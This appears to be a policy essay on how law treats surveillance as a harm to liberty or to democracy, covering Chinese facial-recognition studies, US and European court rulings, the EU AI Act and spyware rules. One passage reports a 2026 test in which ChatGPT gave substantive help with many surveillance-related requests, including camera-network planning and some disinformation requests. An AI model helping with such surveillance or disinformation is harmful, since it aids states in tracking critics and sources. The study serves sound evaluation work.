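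Press freedom groups have an interest in concluding that surveillance deters sources, and their evidence comes mostly from journalists. But reporters know when a source stops answering, even if they can only guess why. Their accounts are better evidence of changed behaviour than a poll about privacy, though they don't show how many stories the public has lost.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

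Political outcomes are the hardest to study. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local unrest in China leads the police to buy facial recognition, and whether places that have bought it then have less unrest. The study compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

The data on unrest come from a database that extracts events from news reports, and cover 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (such as to boycott) between 2014 and 2020. The data on purchases come from a search of almost 3 million government contracts, which found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.

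One study found that the police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest (a typical amount of variation) was followed by a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Timing alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for software. The researchers therefore used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it is unlikely to affect police software purchases months later in any other way. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest these predicted, the researchers found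 a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38.

Police departments that bought the software also bought more cameras. A year later they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks. This fits Tokson's worry that automation will leave fewer people in a position to refuse an order.

Finding out whether the software works is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people out does so less where the police already have more of the software. In simplified form, their equation is:

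unrest = a × software + b × protest weather + c × (protest weather × software) + other factors

According to the estimates, the software weakens the effect of protest weather. The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of software and about 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more.

| One standard deviation more of | Reduction in the effect of protest weather |
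|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62% |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The last two rows are checks on other explanations. If facial recognition were only a sign of a modern, well-run local government, purchases by hospitals and schools should also be associated with less unrest. If earlier unrest had calmed a place by itself, for instance because a general crackdown followed, the last row should show it.

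These checks are good but not conclusive, because purchases of the software are not random in the way the weather is. Officials who buy a lot of it may also suppress protest in ways that contracts do not record. The estimate is also imprecise. The data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half, and two of the four versions of the analysis pass only a loose test of statistical significance. Censorship could distort the news reports, though the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

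Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that people were afraid to protest. Protests may have become rarer because people stayed at home out of fear, or because the police found and detained the organisers.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, tries to separate two explanations: that surveillance frightens people out of protesting, and that it helps authorities stop protests before they start. It combines data on 136,330 protests in China with a map of cameras that software detected in 8.2 million street-view pictures. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests, although visible cameras ought to frighten people. There were fewer protests within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, but some may have moved a few streets away. Cities whose authorities had bought facial recognition did have fewer protests,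 especially where cameras were also dense.

This is a correlation, and people may also fear facial recognition because they know it can identify them. But the pattern suggests that much of the effect comes from the police stopping organisers early, as they did in Moscow. If so, facial recognition can harm democracy even if the public isn't afraid of it. When the police detain the person who would have called a protest, everyone who would have joined loses the chance, including people who never think about cameras.

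Both Chinese studies count protests rather than participants, so they provide little evidence about turnout. Their findings may also not apply well to democracies, where the police usually need a reason to detain an organiser and newspapers can ask what that reason was. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) noted that there was still little research on how surveillance technology at protests affects activists or the police.

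### False alarms and missed threats

Some political scientists doubt that these tools will make autocrats as secure as the Chinese results suggest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026, *Journal of Democracy*) describes "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold, just as a face-matching camera does. A low threshold leads the police to harass many harmless people and make enemies of them, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice.

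Real opponents are even rarer in a population than wanted people are in a street, so most alerts are false. For example, a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, also flags about 10,000 others. People then adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and the system's training data go out of date. Local officials who want to please their superiors also distort the figures.

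Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in thinking that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. At the false-alarm rate of London's police cameras in 2024, scanning a million people would produce only about 30 false alarms. But London's police were looking for particular faces, and no photograph can show who will decide to protest in the future. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already has on file. Police who use it to find known organisers largely avoid the dilemma, which may be why facial recognition seems to have worked in China.

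An autocrat may also not much mind false alarms. Holding the wrong person for three hours takes the police little effort and may frighten her friends. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that resentment accumulates, and their main example is China's pandemic health code, an app that showed whether a person could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anger at the restrictions led to the blank-paper protests that November, after which the government lifted most of the rules while detaining some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". Most of the anger was about lockdowns, though, which people would have hated even if the app had never made a mistake.

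Their Iranian example is more telling. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by shooting protesters, and more than 30,000 people may have died, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The cameras did not prevent an uprising, although nobody can tell how many smaller protests they prevented.

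The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. *AI-tocracy* measures ordinary local unrest up to 2020, while Anastasopoulos and Lian focus mostly on rare national revolts. Facial recognition could make small protests less common and still fail to prevent a revolt when a whole country is angry. It could even make a revolt harder to predict, because small protests are one way a government without free elections learns what people want.

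Fear also harms rulers, because it hides what people think of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" for pretending to be loyal and keeping grievances private. In Karpa's experiment, a single reminder of surveillance made people less willing to say whether protest is justified, so a poll in a country that watches its citizens can easily overstate support for the government. Fear misleads citizens too. A woman who never hears her neighbours complain may conclude that she is the only one with a complaint, and so stay home from a protest even if she is not afraid.

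## How law sorts the two harms, and what follows

Courts mostly settle disputes between particular people, or between a person and the state, so they handle harms to liberty much more easily than harms to democracy. The woman who stays home because her neighbours seem content would have trouble finding a court to hear her. Nobody has read her messages or stopped her in the street, and she can't name the person who kept her neighbours quiet.

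Few laws use either label, but lawyers make a similar choice when they decide whether a complaint concerns privacy, assembly or elections. That choice has five consequences.

| What the choice affects | If the harm is to liberty | If the harm is to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person under surveillance, or someone at real risk of it | Usually a regulator, a parliament or a candidate, and seldom an ordinary voter |
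| What the complainant must prove | That the state interfered with this person, after which the state has to justify itself | An effect on an election, the press or public debate, or a risk of one |
| Which exceptions apply | Crime, security and sometimes the economy | Often a shorter list, though national security usually stays on it |
| What the remedy is | Money, deletion or release | New rules or, rarely, a new election |
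| Whether the law licenses or bans | Usually a licence, such as a warrant | A stronger argument for a ban, at least on some purposes |

These are only tendencies, and the last row turns out to be the least reliable.

### Who may complain

A U.S. federal court hears a case only if the person bringing it has standing, meaning that they have suffered an injury, or face a real risk of one, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

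After the president sent troops to help control riots in Detroit in 1967, the US Army began collecting information about civilian political activity to be better prepared next time. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists argued before the US Supreme Court that the programme's mere existence deterred people from speaking and meeting. The majority thought the programme fairly harmless. By its account, most of the information came from the press and some from agents who sat in on public meetings, and the Army's roughly 1,000 field agents spent 94% of their time on other work. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, repeated the activists' allegations that undercover agents had infiltrated civilian groups and that the Army kept files on nearly every activist organisation in the country. The Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, so no trial settled which description was right.

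Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that a subjective "chill" could not stand in for a specific harm, present or threatened. The activists' lawyer had also hurt their case by telling the trial judge that his clients were not "cowed and chilled" themselves, but represented millions of less courageous Americans. Burger answered that people cannot sue over injuries to others. This rule makes it hard to sue over a democratic harm, because anyone bold enough to sue the Army has evidently not been silenced, and those who have been are unlikely to sue.

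Burger thought Congress should supervise the executive through its committees and its control of spending. In this case Congress did that quite well. A Senate subcommittee held hearings, and the Army cut the programme back and destroyed its computer records, except for one copy kept for the lawsuit. But the activists had taken their facts from a magazine article, and Congress might not have learned of the programme if nobody had been willing to talk to the magazine. Congress is also a poor check on surveillance that helps its majority party.

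The Court was stricter in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2013). A 2008 law let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time, without showing a judge that each target was a foreign agent. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who talked to likely targets sued on the day it passed. By five votes to four, the justices held that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The majority thought the plaintiffs were relying on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law rather than another power, that the special surveillance court would approve, that the collection would succeed, and that it would catch conversations with the plaintiffs.

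Suppose each of the five had an 80% chance of coming true. For any one contact, the chance of all five is about 33% (0.8⁵). But a lawyer with ten such contacts would have about a 98% chance that the government would intercept her conversations with at least one of them. This assumes the ten cases are independent, which they aren't, because a single refusal by the surveillance court might protect all ten. Even so, interception that is unlikely for any one contact can be fairly likely for a person with many. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

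The majority wanted specific facts about whom the government was targeting, but the government keeps those facts secret. Somebody suggested at the hearing that officials could share them with a judge in private. The majority reasonably objected that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the judge dismissed it.

The plaintiffs also argued that the risk of surveillance was already harming them, since they avoided some calls and would have to travel to talk in person. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money because of their fears. He added in a footnote that it makes no difference if other people refuse to talk to the plaintiffs because they fear surveillance. Under this ruling, the loss of sources that Szabolcs Panyi and other journalists describe does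 not give a reporter standing to sue in an American federal court.

Just over three months after the ruling, newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents, and some later plaintiffs could say much more about what the government collected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used this information to keep a case going for years, but eventually lost because the government invoked state secrets.

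The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024). The applicants were the chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked for or advised campaign groups, and none could show that anybody had spied on them. Burger had held that the mere existence of a surveillance programme was not enough for a case, but the European judges held that the mere existence of the Polish laws interfered with the applicants' private lives. This was mainly because the laws let the authorities intercept practically anybody's communications without ever telling them, and people who suspected surveillance had no effective way to challenge it.

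The court has accepted complaints of this kind since *Klass v Germany* in 1978. In that case it warned that a secret surveillance law could destroy democracy in the name of defending it, but it upheld the German law.

These rulings do not let just anyone sue over damage to democracy. According to the summary of *M.L. v. Poland*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected 927 applications about Poland's restriction of abortion because the women had given no evidence that they were at real risk of being directly affected. A woman can usually give some evidence of how an abortion law affects her, but a person under secret surveillance cannot. The court therefore relaxes the evidence requirement to make up for secrecy, and would probably not do so for someone who objects in principle to a marked police van with a face-scanning camera on the roof.

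The Polish applicants saw their case as partly political. According to EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens' privacy rights*, they argued that sham oversight of the secret services violated their rights "as active citizens". The judges decided the whole case under Article 8, which protects private life. This did not disadvantage the applicants, because they had got into court by claiming a breach of privacy.

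### Proof and exceptions

Once the Polish applicants had established an interference, the government had to justify it. The European judges found that a Polish court approving surveillance did not have to check for reasonable suspicion against the target. Nobody had to tell the target afterwards, even when telling them could do no harm. Under a separate anti-terrorism law, the head of the security agency could order surveillance for three months without independent approval, and one of the officials supervising this power, the prosecutor general, was also the justice minister.

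The applicants did not have to show that surveillance had stopped any newspaper story from being written. But some of these faults endanger elections as well as privacy, since a minister who supervises surveillance may be tempted to use it against rivals. The anti-corruption agency that asked for the surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza was one of the Polish services with these surveillance powers. A privacy ruling can therefore protect the political opposition without proof that the opposition was harmed.

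Directly proving harm to democracy is much harder. Courts hearing election challenges typically ask whether the wrongdoing could have changed the result, and in the Polish case nobody can know that.

The label also affects which defences a government can use. Article 8 of the European Convention lets a state interfere with private life for the sake of its "economic well-being", among other reasons, but Articles 10 and 11, on expression and assembly, do not mention the economy. A government that scanned faces at a march to protect the city's shops could use this defence against a complaint about privacy but not against one about assembly. The difference is small in practice, because the government would probably cite the prevention of disorder, which all three articles allow as a reason.

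The right to free elections, set out in a protocol to the Convention, has no list of permitted reasons for restricting it. The court allows restrictions as long as they leave the essence of the right intact. The right covers elections to the legislature, so it offers some protection to a hacked candidate but little to a hacked editor.

### Remedies

Compensation works best for harms to liberty, as when the Metropolitan Police paid Shaun Thompson for mistakenly stopping him. The Polish applicants asked for no damages and said a finding in their favour was enough. The court ordered Poland to pay three of them a little over €3,000 in costs.

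The judgment was valuable because it obliged Poland to fix its law, under the supervision of a committee of the Council of Europe's member governments. Better rules would protect everyone in Poland who owns a phone, so a complaint about privacy can produce the kind of general remedy that a democratic harm needs. But the process is slow. The applicants went to the court in 2017 and won in 2024, and Poland held two parliamentary elections in between.

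Courts can also annul an election. Romania's constitutional court did so in December 2024, days before the presidential run-off, after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who had led the first round. The case was not about surveillance, but it shows the difficulty with this remedy. The court cancelled every vote, including those of people who had chosen that candidate for reasons unrelated to the online campaign.

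### Two texts that name both harms

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, treats the two kinds of harm separately. Article 4 covers human rights, and Article 5 covers democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The European Union, Britain, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. The convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

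Article 4 requires governments to take measures "to ensure" that the use of AI is consistent with their human rights obligations, while Article 5 requires only measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. A government that tries and fails has therefore arguably met its duty under Article 5 but not under Article 4. Article 14 also requires accessible and effective remedies for violations of human rights, but no article requires remedies for damage to democracy. So even a treaty with democracy in its title gives individuals more help with harms to liberty than with harms to democracy.

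The treaty does not reserve bans for either kind of harm, however. Governments have to consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Intelligence agencies are the main users of spyware, so this exclusion covers much of what people worry about. The understanding offers little protection unless someone outside the agency can check compliance. Kalniņa and Noyes, in *Guarding Democracy in the Age of AI*, call the number of signatories promising but think that national discretion and the enforcement mechanisms leave the treaty's effect uncertain.

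The EU's Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction. Article 34 requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services create. It puts effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression, in one category and effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and public security in another.

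The separate heading does help here. A platform has to consider foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so nobody has to prove that an election went wrong, and the European Commission can act without waiting for a voter with standing to sue. Eleven days after the Romanian annulment, it opened proceedings against TikTok over how the company had handled risks to elections. But Article 34 binds companies, so a police force that scans a crowd has no duties under it.

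### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, blurs the two harms in its statement of purpose. It aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy", as if democracy were one of the rights. Its detailed rules sort AI systems by what people use them for.

| Use | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
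| Using biometric data to infer an individual's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Banned, with exceptions for some police work | 2 February 2025 |
| Live identification of people in public places by police | Banned except for three purposes | 2 February 2025 |
| Other remote identification, such as searching an archive for a face | High-risk, so allowed under conditions | 2 December 2027 |
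| Systems meant to influence an election or how people vote | High-risk, so allowed under conditions | 2 December 2027 |

The police may use live identification to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for people suspected of certain serious offences. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 5*. The European Union's *Annex II* (2024) lists the offences, which include terrorism, murder, kidnapping and drug trafficking.

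Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and it may set stricter limits. The police have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for.

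These rules are much narrower than London's, which cover anyone wanted by the courts. A London watchlist of 10,000 names could hardly meet the requirement of a specific target. The list of offences also protects protesters better, because holding up a banner is not on it, but it would not protect them from a government that prosecutes its opponents as terrorists.

The Act is weaker when the police photograph a crowd and identify people later. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let the police use facial recognition to find people who attended anyway. Those people faced a fine of about €500. If the police had identified people as they marched, they would have broken the Act, since attending a march is not an offence that carries a four-year sentence. If they had taken pictures and searched a database the following week, the stricter rule would not have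 applied. The conditions for such searches, which in most cases include approval by a judge or an administrative authority, were not yet in force. A fine that arrives a week later deters people from marching about as much as one issued on the day.

Those conditions will apply later than legislators first planned. An amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the group that includes biometrics and elections. France is due to elect a president in the spring of 2027 and Poland a parliament that autumn, both before the rules on election software apply. The amending law also added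 two bans that address harm to individuals, which took effect on 2 December 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's regulator, explains that they cover systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent.

The EU's treaties also affect the classification, because every EU law must be based on a power that the member states have given the Union. The limits on police use of remote biometric identification are based on the power to protect personal data, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Most of the other bans are based on the power to regulate the internal market. In law, then, the limit on scanning faces at a protest is a data protection rule. As a result, Ireland and Denmark can be exempt from the Act's limits on police biometrics, because they have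 special arrangements that keep them out of parts of EU police cooperation.

Finally, the Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, military or defence purposes, even if those systems harm democracy. An intelligence service could therefore run cameras that the police could not, and a complaint about them would have to rely on the European Convention, as the Polish case did.

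### What AI companies forbid

Governments increasingly use private companies' AI models to write software and analyse what they collect, so the companies' rules matter too. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 put surveillance under a heading on respecting privacy, and political campaigning and election interference under one on empowering people. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 also separated the two subjects, grouping surveillance with censorship and policing and giving democratic processes their own heading.

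The headings partly match how strict OpenAI's rules are. Its general rule against monitoring and profiling people made an exception if they had authorised it, while its rule against political campaigning had no such exception, presumably because one voter cannot consent on behalf of the rest. But the privacy section also banned live biometric identification by police in public places, with none of the AI Act's exceptions.

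Software does not necessarily behave as the rules require. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the public version of ChatGPT with surveillance-related requests between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests written in plain language. It helped with 6 of 7 requests about planning surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only 4 of 11 about disinformation and censorship.

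This could suggest that the software blocks harms to democracy more reliably than harms to liberty, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If the two categories didn't really differ, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15. ChatGPT also helped with only 2 of 7 requests to plan automated surveillance, which doesn't fit the pattern. A simpler explanation is that a request to design a network of 500 cameras looks like ordinary engineering, and a railway station might have good reason to make it, while a request for fake news looks harmful.

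Hussain chose the requests to show what ChatGPT could produce, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it helps people who want to spy on others. One person judged all the answers, but two AI models agreed with those judgments in at least 84% of cases. Much of the information is available elsewhere, but Hussain worries that a chatbot gathers it in one place and adapts it to the user's needs, which would help a poor police force more than a rich one.

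Companies can also write limits into contracts. Hussain reports that OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the US Department of War prohibits mass domestic surveillance. Because the ban covers only domestic surveillance, it protects the people who can vote the government out, but not foreigners like the journalists at Al Jazeera.

### A warrant or a ban

Some critics hope that calling a harm democratic will justify a ban where a privacy complaint would lead only to a warrant requirement. Their reasoning is attractive, since a warrant suits a harm to one person, whose privacy a judge can weigh against the evidence. But when an editor is hacked, readers who are not suspected of anything can lose a story, and evidence against the editor does not justify their loss.

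The AI Act does not follow this reasoning. It bans the scraping of faces, which is mainly a harm to liberty, and permits software meant to influence elections. There are good reasons for both choices. Scraping collects pictures of millions of people who are not suspected of anything, so a judge has no individual case to consider. Every campaign tries to influence voters, and banning software for it could itself harm democracy.

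Supporters of a ban on live facial recognition haven't needed to call it a harm to democracy either. *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (Menéndez González and Mobilio, 2025) recounts that the EU's data protection authorities, whose job is to protect personal data, called in 2021 for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in June 2023 but gave it up in negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. That headline is too strong, because the ban has exceptions.

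In June 1972, a week before *Laird*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on the democratic argument to require a warrant in a case known as *Keith*. The case involved a man accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The government had tapped calls without asking a judge and said that national security allowed it. The justices disagreed, partly because governments are tempted to treat political dissent as a threat to security. Their ruling still let the government wiretap dissenters with a judge's approval, which seems right, since someone with unpopular opinions may also be planning a bombing. They also suggested that the standards for approval could be looser than for ordinary crime.

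Judges could give more weight to democracy when they decide whether to grant a warrant. They normally ask only whether the suspicion is strong enough. When the target is a journalist or an opposition politician, they could also ask what the public would lose and hear from a lawyer who argues for the public. The European Media Freedom Act moves in this direction for journalists.

Classing a harm as a harm to democracy does justify banning surveillance for certain purposes. No judge should be able to authorise hacking an opposition campaign to learn its plans, or putting people on a watchlist because they marched. If the only loss were to liberty, Berlin's account would let a society trade some of it for enough security. But a government cannot fairly make that trade on behalf of its opponents, because it gains from their loss. The European Court came close to this position in Glukhin's case,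 where the purpose of the search counted against the police.

A ban on using these tools for certain purposes is hard to enforce because an agency can give a different reason. Polish investigators, for example, said they were looking into corruption. Enforcing the ban would require much the same safeguards as a good warrant system, including a sceptical judge, honest records and a duty to tell the target afterwards.

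This difficulty is the best argument for banning a tool. A later parliament can lift a mistaken ban, but if parliament mistakenly allows the tool, the government may use it to stay in power, and there may then be no later parliament willing to ban it. A ban can hurt people like the parents of a kidnapped child whom a camera might have found, and the AI Act's exceptions are largely for them.

The argument's strength depends on the country. Where courts are independent and governments regularly lose elections, facial recognition is unlikely to keep anyone in power. A government that already ignores its courts would ignore the ban too. A ban would do the most good in countries between these extremes, where judges can still stop a government that is testing how much it can get away with.

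## Rules on commercial spyware

Governments have mostly tried to limit commercial spyware rather than ban it, and a few companies, prosecutors and victims have taken its sellers to court.

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Whom it binds | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 4 | Loss of journalists' sources | EU governments | One formal enforcement case, against Hungary |
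| European Parliament's recommendations (2023) | Violations of rights and damage to democracy | Nobody | Not implemented |
| US Executive Order 14093 (2023) | Threats to US security and abuse by foreign governments | US federal agencies | Did not stop an immigration agency's contract with Paragon |
| US blacklists | The same | Companies and people who deal with a listed vendor | NSO Group still listed in June 2026 |
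| Pall Mall code for states (2025) | Irresponsible use of hacking tools | Nobody | Support from more than 20 governments |
| WhatsApp's case against NSO | Misuse of a company's systems | NSO | $4.4 million and an order to leave WhatsApp alone |
| Greek prosecution | Breach of privacy | Four people linked to Intellexa | Convictions, with sentences suspended pending appeal |

### Protection for journalists

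Since 8 August 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) has forbidden EU governments from putting spyware on any device that journalists or other editorial staff use. The ban also covers people who might know a journalist's sources because of a regular or professional relationship with the journalist, such as a live-in partner or the newsroom's cybersecurity expert.

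The Act's preamble calls media freedom a pillar of democracy and describes trust between journalists and their sources as the core of the profession. It also states that spyware discourages economic activity in the media, because the EU passed the law under its power to regulate the internal market. For the same reason, the Act covers media work only if it is an economic activity. Freelancing counts, but a student who publishes a protest newsletter without pay probably doesn't qualify.

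The ban has exceptions. A government may use spyware on a protected person's device to investigate that person or another protected person for a serious crime. A judge or another independent authority must approve the surveillance, normally in advance, and review it regularly. The government must also show that an overriding public interest justifies the surveillance and that less intrusive methods would not be enough.

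The most valuable part is the requirement that the government be investigating the protected person for a crime, because it bars a government from hacking a reporter just to learn which official has been talking to her. Article 4 is looser about ordinary searches and wiretaps, which a government may use to identify a source if the public interest is strong enough.

The list of crimes is long, however, and includes any offence that national law treats as serious and that carries a maximum sentence of at least five years. The threshold falls to three years for 32 categories of offence that EU countries listed to speed up the surrender of suspects to one another. Those categories include corruption, fraud and helping people enter a country illegally. A reporter who sails with a migrant rescue ship could therefore lose the Act's protection in a country whose prosecutors treat rescue as smuggling.

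Kermer, in *How far does Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act go*, counts facial recognition among the technologies covered by the Act's ban on intrusive surveillance software. This seems wrong, because the Act defines such software as a product designed to exploit vulnerabilities in other products, and a street camera doesn't do that. If police pointed a face-scanning camera at a newspaper's door to identify its sources, the looser rules on ordinary surveillance would apply.

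Kermer also worries that governments could avoid the ban by hiring a private company to do the hacking, since the final text dropped the European Parliament's wording on private entities. The preamble does say that journalists need protection even when the authorities use private parties to deploy spyware, but a preamble only guides judges in interpreting the rules.

Some critics think the Act makes matters worse. Kermer (2024), in *Article 4 of the European media freedom act*, argues that the article "essentially legalises the use of spyware", and *Challenges ahead*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says that the text promotes it. They are right that a government can now cite an EU law when it hacks a journalist. But governments were already hacking journalists under national laws, some with weaker conditions, and the Act lets countries keep or adopt stricter ones. If it is enforced,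 the Act does most for journalists in countries with weak laws.

Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission took its first steps in December 2025, when it opened a case against Hungary and began less formal talks with several other countries. According to *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD* (Barki, 2026), the Commission objected that Hungarian law did not adequately protect journalists' sources and confidential communications or give journalists enough recourse to the courts. Such a case starts with a formal letter and can end in fines, usually years later. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) has a section on media freedom that covers public broadcasters, state advertising and abusive lawsuits, but it does not mention spyware.

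In August 2026 the European Federation of Journalists judged that four EU countries had implemented the Act properly and 23 had not, according to NUNS's *EMFA's first birthday with a broken promise to journalists*. The federation was particularly alarmed about spyware in France, Greece, Hungary and Italy. The press freedom group IPI looked at eight countries and found that only Finland had fully adopted the Act's standards. Both assessments cover the whole Act, so a country may have failed on state advertising and still protect its reporters' phones. Because EU regulations apply directly, a hacked journalist can rely on Article 4 in a national court even if her parliament has not acted, provided she finds out about the hack.

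### The Parliament's inquiry and the national security claim

The European Parliament wanted to help all victims of spyware, not only journalists. In June 2023, after its inquiry into Pegasus, it asked the Commission to propose legislation. It also called for an EU fund to cover victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine phones for free, and it wanted governments to tell people afterwards that they had been under surveillance. The Parliament would have let governments use spyware, but only if they had investigated past abuses and brought their laws up to European standards. It asked the Commission to check by the end of 2023 whether they had done so.

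The Parliament's recommendations are not binding, and only the Commission can propose EU laws. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the inquiry, told Rijtano in 2026 that "nothing has been done". This is nearly right, but the Media Freedom Act gives journalists part of what the Parliament wanted for everyone. It requires each country to name an independent body to help journalists use their right to go to court, and its preamble says that people should in principle learn of secret surveillance in due time. The Act would not help Krzysztof Brejza, the hacked Polish campaign manager, because he is a politician.

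Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted the inquiry's report, said that governments refused to cooperate because they considered spyware a matter of national security and therefore not the EU's business. They base this position on the EU's founding treaty, which gives the Union only the powers that its members have granted it. Under Article 4(2), national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." They argue that EU law therefore cannot regulate how intelligence agencies hack phones to protect national security.

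The same dispute shaped the Media Freedom Act. An earlier version of Article 4 explicitly allowed surveillance of journalists on national security grounds. EPD's *What democracy won and lost in the EMFA trilogues* (2024) notes that the final text no longer does. But the article's last paragraph says that the Act respects governments' responsibilities under the treaties, and the preamble refers to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Kermer reports concerns among members of the European Parliament that the exception has come back through the "backdoor".

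The EU's Court of Justice has rejected the broadest form of the governments' claim. In a 2020 case about stored phone and internet records, it held that a government does not escape EU law simply by saying that a measure protects national security. But the court also said that while EU privacy rules cover orders to telephone companies, interception by a state's own agencies is mostly a matter for national law. Agencies usually operate spyware themselves, so governments have a better case on spyware than they had on phone records. Article 4, however, addresses governments directly, and judges will have to decide how far its last paragraph limits the rest of it.

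National control has some advantages. An agency that answers to a national parliament is closer to voters than one that answers to officials in Brussels, and some secrets would be harder to keep among 27 countries. But these advantages justify national control only if the national parliament or courts can find out what the agency did. In practice, a government that invokes national security decides for itself whether the limits apply, and it faces the temptation, which the US Supreme Court recognised in *Keith*, to treat its critics as a threat.

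The claim also concerns only who makes the rules. Every EU country is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights did not treat national security as a bar to ruling on Poland's secret services in 2024.

### What Washington buys and blocks

President Biden's Executive Order 14093, signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government. Signs of improper use include hacking journalists, activists or political figures to curb dissent, and monitoring Americans without their consent. An agency head can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

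The order has large gaps. It doesn't bind state or local police, and it doesn't cover software that the government writes itself. It also doesn't protect people hacked by American agencies, who have to rely on the ordinary law of searches and warrants. The order is meant to make vendors more careful about their other customers, because they could lose a very rich one, the US government.

President Trump did not revoke the order when he cancelled many of Biden's in 2025, but its effect depends on how agencies apply it. In September 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, whose software Italian intelligence services used on migrant rights activists. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, and the agency lifted the pause at the end of August 2025. By then an American investment fund had bought Paragon.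 Anyone applying the order to Paragon has to decide whether Italy's surveillance was improper, even though an Italian parliamentary committee found it lawful.

The United States also blacklists vendors. The Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List in November 2021, so American companies need a licence, usually refused, to sell them technology. It added Intellexa in 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury froze the American assets of Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, and barred Americans from doing business with him. These measures hurt vendors because their business depends on American computers, software and banks.

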